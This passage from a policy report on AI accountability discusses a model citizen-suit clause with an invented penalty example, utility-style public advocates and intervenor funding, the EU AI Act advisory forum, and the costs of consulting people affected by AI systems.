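6. The court may order compliance and a penalty of up to $200 per affected person per day. The penalty may not exceed $5,000 per person or 2% of the defendant's yearly revenue in total. It goes to a public fund for testing AI systems.
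7. A defendant that loses pays the claimant's reasonable legal costs. A claimant pays the defendant's only if the suit was frivolous.
8. Nothing here limits anyone's right to claim damages under another law.

The first part is narrower than the Clean Air Act's "any person" because someone the software has scored has a better chance of showing an injury in federal court. Testers can still sue, since the software scores them too, though they may have to use a state court. The two-month rule responds to *Gwaltney*, because a vendor can change a setting on the day a notice arrives and change it back once the threat of a lawsuit has passed.

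Under the fourth part, a judge would have to check whether the attorney general was really pursuing the case, as the judge in *Laidlaw* did. The fifth part settles in advance the question the government has raised in Mississippi. Because the money goes into a public fund, the claimant has no reason to prefer a lucrative violation to a harmful one. Her lawyers still have some incentive to bill extra hours, so a judge should check their bills.

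The figures in this example are invented. The Act gives screening companies 14 days to correct a disputed record and makes them publish the number of late corrections every month. One vendor has a yearly revenue of $20 million.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 January 2028 | The vendor reports 40 late corrections in December |
| 10 January | A tenants' union with an affected member sends its notice |
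| 5 February | The vendor reports 30 late corrections in January |
| 5 March | The vendor reports 20 late corrections in February |
| 10 March | The 60 days end, and the attorney general has not sued |
| 13 March | The union sues |
| October | The judge rules for the union |

The vendor has made 90 late corrections, which were 20 days late on average and never more than 25. At $200 per day, no single penalty exceeds the $5,000 cap. The largest possible total is 90 × 20 × $200, or $360,000, which is below the limit of 2% of revenue, $400,000.

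Judges in environmental cases consider how much a violator saved by breaking the law. This vendor saved $150,000 by leaving two jobs on its corrections team unfilled. A penalty of $150,000 would only take back the saving, and since many violators never get caught, breaking the law would still be profitable on average. The judge therefore sets the penalty at $225,000. The union's lawyers worked 400 hours at $350 an hour, so the vendor also pays them $140,000, for a total of $365,000.

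If the vendor had filled the jobs as soon as it got the notice and made every correction on time from January on, the union could not have sued, because December would have been the only month with a breach. If the attorney general had sued on 1 March, the union could have joined that case but not brought its own.

The caps matter more when a breach is widespread but trivial. Suppose the same vendor printed an old phone number in notices to 40,000 applicants. At $1,500 per applicant, the top rate for unwanted calls and texts, the vendor would owe $60 million, three times its yearly revenue. Under the model clause it would owe nothing if it corrected the number within 60 days, and at most $400,000 if it did not.

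The 90 applicants get none of the penalty. An applicant who lost a flat because of a late correction would have to claim compensation under another law, but she could use the vendor's published figures and the judge's findings as evidence. The union gets its legal costs only after it wins in October, so until then it needs other funding or lawyers willing to wait for payment.

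## Who speaks for affected people, and who pays

In the invented case against the screening vendor, the tenants' union sued in March and could not recover its legal costs until October. Many tenants' groups could not wait that long for the money. Consultations, complaints and lawsuits all take time, expertise and money, and most affected non-users are short of them. US states have dealt with a similar problem in electricity regulation for more than forty years by appointing officials to represent customers, and some also pay outside groups to take part.

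### Public advocates

An electricity company often has a local monopoly, so a state commission decides how much it may charge. The commission holds hearings that resemble trials, and it must base its decision on the evidence presented there. The company can pass the cost of its lawyers and experts on to its customers, but it makes little sense for a customer facing an increase of $10 a month to hire her own.

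Most states therefore have a public office that represents customers. It may be an independent agency, part of the attorney general's office or, rarely, part of the legislature (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, *Powering Participation*, 2026). In California, the governor appoints the head of the Public Advocates Office and the state senate confirms the choice. The office can take part in the commission's cases and demand information from utilities. The bill SB 24 would give it the same general authority as the commission to obtain information and review a company's accounts, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

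These offices can be fairly cheap. Michigan collects about $1.9 million a year from utilities for its attorney general's work on behalf of customers. There is also some evidence that they work. *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2014) linked them to lower permitted profits for utilities. But a state that creates such an office may also appoint tougher commissioners, so the office may not be the only cause. Westbrook and colleagues add that these offices can lack money and knowledge of how a decision affects particular communities.

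An advocate for people affected by AI could demand test results that a rejected rental applicant would never see. But the advocate would need a proceeding to take part in, and private screening software normally has none because it doesn't need official approval. A law could give the advocate a right to comment on impact assessments and require whoever approves the system to answer in writing.

Dutch cities already have something similar for their own systems. De Troya and colleagues explain that the city council appoints a municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and that the city must cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. The ombudsman cannot require a private landlord to cooperate.

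### Paying outside groups

Thirteen US states have programmes that pay outside groups to take part in utility cases, which is known as intervenor compensation. California's is the largest and began in 1981. It works like this, according to the CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Program* (the CPUC is the state's utilities commission) and the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1474* (2024):

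1. Within 30 days of a preliminary hearing, the group gives notice that it will claim and estimates its costs. It must also show financial hardship, for instance by showing that each of its members has little at stake compared with the cost of taking part.
2. The group submits evidence and records its hours.
3. Within 60 days of the final decision, it claims its costs and explains its "substantial contribution".
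4. The commission has 75 days to decide. It can refuse to pay for work that duplicated someone else's.
5. The utility generally pays, and recovers the money from its customers.

A group's contribution is substantial if it helped the commission by offering an argument or recommendation that the commission adopted at least in part. A group can therefore lose most of a case and still get some money.

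Illinois set a stricter test, paying a group only if the commission adopted its material recommendation on a significant issue. This gave groups a reason to avoid new or unpopular arguments, and few applied. In 2025 the state granted seven requests worth $468,730, while its fund held more than $6 million. Since June 2026, a group has been eligible for payment unless the commission finds its participation immaterial. A 2024 California bill also proposed a looser test, but utilities objected that their customers would pay for frivolous claims.

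California's test can also leave critics unpaid when a company withdraws its proposal before a ruling. In 2011, AT&T withdrew its bid for T-Mobile before the commission had ruled on it. The commission paid consumer groups that had raised concerns about the merger, but a court later held that it could pay only for work that had influenced an order or ruling. Under the same rule, if a vendor dropped a flawed hiring tool after criticism, the critics might get nothing, even though the job applicants had got what they wanted. An AI law should allow payment for work that contributes to a withdrawal.

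The sums can be large. The Utility Reform Network, or TURN, claimed $26.4 million between 2020 and early 2024 and received $24.8 million, according to an Orange County Register article on its website. Its 12 lawyers and five policy analysts work on about 100 cases in a typical year. In May 2026, the CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2026) awarded it $289,380 for its part in a single decision.

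The money often arrives late. A state audit found that the commission decided only 6% of claims on time between 2008 and 2012. The CPUC's August list, *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026), still included claims from October 2024. One organisation told Westbrook and colleagues that it gets paid, on average, about 30 months after a case starts. Some groups borrow at 9% or 10% interest while they wait, and one took its banker to meet the commissioners.

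Michigan avoids much of this delay by awarding grants to groups in advance. An independent board distributes about $2.1 million a year and pays up to 85% of each grant as the group spends it. In one case, a utility asked to raise residential rates by 13.9% and got 6.38% after two funded groups opposed the increase.

The board estimates that such work saves customers far more than it costs. Its figures need care because it lists the same $124 million saving in full for each of two groups. Westbrook and colleagues also have an interest in the subject, since two of them work for the Environmental Defense Fund, which was already receiving these payments in the 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Involvement Pays for Consumer Groups*. Still, if the groups deserved credit for only a small part of the savings, that part would exceed the grants.

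### The AI Act's advisory forum

The EU has given outside groups seats on the AI Act's advisory forum, and the European Commission's *Article 67* sets out the forum's rules. The Commission appoints the members, who must have "recognised expertise in the field of AI" and represent a balance of commercial and non-commercial interests. The forum meets at least twice a year and may prepare opinions when the Commission or the AI Board, a body of national representatives, asks for them.

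The Commission received more than 700 applications and announced the forum's 174 members on 1 June 2026. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which has one of five additional permanent seats, gives 19 June as the date of the first meeting (FRA, 2026). ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, about a fifth of the total. ECNL, a legal group that supports civil society, has a seat itself. The Commission may still have met the balance rule, because academics may also count as non-commercial. But some non-profits may represent businesses, so groups that speak for affected people could hold fewer than 36 seats.

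The selection finished nine months after applications closed. By then, the EU had done much of its work on the rules for high-risk systems and on amending the Act. ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* says that talks on the amendments took place with "a small group of mostly industry representatives".

Forum members serve without pay, according to a notice from the industry network ECTP. A large company can treat the meetings as part of an employee's job, but a small claimants' group may have to give up other work to attend. In *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) asked private foundations to cover the costs of civil society members. According to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, influence without the forum often depended on contacts in Brussels, which groups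 close to affected people tend to lack.

The Commission must consult the forum when it requests technical standards for AI, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains. But Article 67 does not require the Commission to follow the forum's advice or reply to it. The forum can at least publish its concerns in its annual report. A simple improvement would be to let the forum give opinions without an invitation and to require the Commission to respond in writing within, say, 90 days.

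### What AI companies offer

AI companies have a few channels for people who don't use their products, and the strongest exist because of the law. Non-users in Europe can object to OpenAI training on their personal data through a form that the Italian regulator secured in 2023. Companies must normally answer requests under EU data protection law within a month. US state privacy laws give some similar rights but usually exempt information that was already public.

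The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal material and to tell that person what they decided. A woman who finds an illegal generated image of herself on a social network can use this procedure without an account. It is less clear whether she could use it for an image that a chatbot showed to one user in private.

Some companies have also set up outside boards. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow the board's rulings on particular posts. It must also respond to the board's wider recommendations, but it can reject them.

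An Instagram user reported an AI-generated nude image that resembled an Indian public figure. Meta closed the report automatically because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours. The user appealed to Meta's Oversight Board, and Meta removed the image after the board took the case. The user was not the woman the image resembled. An appeal requires an account, so a victim who had never joined would have needed someone else to appeal for her.

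Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects some of its directors. That could make the company more careful about harming people who never used its systems, but the trust's job is not to hear their complaints.

Companies also ask the public for advice. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a research model on the results. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave, and changed some of its published rules afterwards. These exercises can influence how a model generally behaves. But the organisers looked for a cross-section of the public, which may include few people harmed by AI, and the companies decided which suggestions to accept.

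### Who chose the representative?

Nobody elects TURN or a digital rights group. An official advocate has a stronger democratic claim to represent people, because voters choose the governor who makes the appointment. But a governor who wants AI companies to invest in the state may prefer a quiet advocate. Michigan's grants board has some protection against this. The governor appoints its five members but must choose four from a consumer council's nominees and one from the attorney general's. Members cannot have recent financial ties to utilities.

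A few established groups can also end up with most of the money. California has a separate programme that pays people who challenge insurance prices. In 2025, Consumer Watchdog received about $1.43 million from it, or 97% of the total (Araullo, *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*). Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026) reports that the state's insurance commissioner proposed changes to diversify the recipients. Consumer Watchdog replied that the sum included late payments for work going back to 2021, and that difficulty getting paid was a main barrier to taking part.

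Consumer Watchdog has an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible. A programme that pays years late favours groups with large reserves. Faster payment may not be enough to attract new groups. In 2024 Maine started offering money at the beginning of cases, but by May 2026 only one group had applied. Several people told Westbrook and colleagues that groups also need help finding lawyers and understanding the procedure. One said customers about to lose their electricity often go unheard even where groups can get paid.

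Affected people also disagree with one another, so an advocate who claims to speak for all of them will disappoint some. A renter with an old eviction may want landlords to stop using screening scores, while one with a clean record may benefit from them. Chatbot users may want their conversations kept private, but someone a user has threatened would want the company to call the police.

The law should therefore say whom the advocate represents. For AI, that could be affected non-users, since companies already have a commercial reason to listen to customers. The advocate should publish the main objections it decided not to pursue, and a separate fund could pay a group that disagrees with it. Colorado's utility law is meant to pay only groups whose perspective differs from the official advocate's, but it names no source for the money, and the state has never paid anyone under it.

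### The case against wider participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that involving more people in more decisions about AI is the wrong way to make it democratic. He raises five objections:

- AI does not in itself need the kind of democratic approval that a government's power over its citizens needs.
- Wider participation would duplicate the work of legislatures, agencies and other existing institutions.
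- Participation takes a lot of time and money, which leads to injustice.
- Participants can overlook moral problems and create new ones.
- Democratising AI is not the right kind of response to the injustices behind the calls for it.

Himmelreich would rather make the agencies and officials who carry out public decisions more democratic.

The point about approval depends on which principle of democracy one accepts. The all-affected principle would give a renter a claim to some influence over a screening score, especially if most landlords in her city use it. Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim argued in *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice* (2020) that the public should have a say in whether to use such tools at all, because technical fixes do not settle that question.

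Duplication is less of a worry in practice than in theory. New York City already had a department to enforce its hiring law, but that department received only two complaints in two years. If existing institutions worked well for people affected by AI systems they never used, there would be much less need for anything else.

Himmelreich's argument about cost is stronger. Unpaid consultation favours people with free time, and even California's paid programme relies heavily on a few organisations. The risk of moral oversights is also real, because bystanders can outvote the people a system harms, as Lagerspetz warned. Consulting the people most affected only reduces this risk, since they can also overlook others.

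The objection about injustice is only partly right. A renter rejected because of someone else's eviction needs a corrected record rather than an invitation to a meeting. But consulting renters early may reveal, before anyone is rejected, that the software confuses people who share a name. Ting-an Lin argues in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (2024) that some ways of democratising AI could reduce injustice, while others could reinforce existing hierarchies.

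Himmelreich's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to asking everyone about everything than to appointing a public advocate. An advocate would make an agency more responsive without requiring thousands of people to attend meetings. De Troya and colleagues cite him when they suggest working with ombudsmen and civil society groups that already act for affected people.

### Asking the same people again and again

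Suppose a state reviews 40 AI assessments a year and, like the city with the fraud software, invites five community organisations to two sessions on each. That makes 400 invitations. If only 20 organisations know the subject, each would be invited to 20 sessions a year, or about one every two and a half weeks. An organisation with three employees would have little time left for the people it helps.

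People also tire of being consulted when nothing changes. In *"We're Over-Researched Here!"*, Tom Clark (2008) interviewed researchers about why people stop taking part in studies. The reasons they gave included a lack of visible results, as well as the cost and time. The same probably applies to consultations. If an organisation has objected to four fraud-detection systems and the state has bought them all, it has good reason to decline when asked about a fifth.

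The state could hold one consultation on all its fraud systems and consult people again only when a system differs in an important way. It should keep earlier objections on file so that nobody has to explain twice why irregular wages cause false flags. Payment helps, but a survivor of abuse may not want to keep describing what happened to her, however much she is paid. The state should not treat a refusal to attend as agreement.

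### A budget for 40 assessments

TURN has 17 legal and policy staff for about 100 cases, so an advocate's office would need about seven for the 40 assessments in this example. Three lawyers and two data scientists at $250,000 each, including overheads, and two outreach workers at $125,000 each would cost $1.5 million. The figure for each lawyer is close to the $257,000 a year that the California bill analysis gives for an administrative law judge. If ten of the assessments are contentious, independent tests of those systems at $20,000 each would bring the total to $1.7 million.

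TURN's awards came to about $6.2 million a year, or roughly $62,000 per case. The per-case figure is only a rough guide, because TURN does not claim for every case and an AI assessment may take less work than a dispute over electricity prices. In the fraud software example, payments to participants totaled $9,000 for the two rounds of sessions.

| Arrangement | What the money pays for | Yearly cost |
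|---|---|---|
| Advocate only | Seven staff for all 40 assessments, with tests of ten systems | $1.7 million |
| Outside groups only | One group for each of the 40 assessments | $2.48 million |
| Both | The advocate's office, plus one group and two rounds of sessions for each of the ten contentious systems | $2.41 million |

Combining the advocate with the groups seems best. The advocate would cover routine systems that no group has time for, and the groups could challenge the advocate where people disagree most. Direct payments to affected people make up only $90,000 of the total, so cutting them would save very little.

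The state could charge companies a flat fee of about $60,000 per assessment, but that might drive small vendors out of the market while barely affecting large ones. It would be fairer to divide most of the charges according to revenue, as Michigan does with utilities. If the companies covered by the law earned $2.41 billion a year in the state, a levy of 0.1% would cover the full cost. Indiana instead pays outside groups from the income of a trust that began with $3 million from a utility's legal settlement. A court could approve a similar trust in a settlement over biased software, particularly for money that class members never claim.
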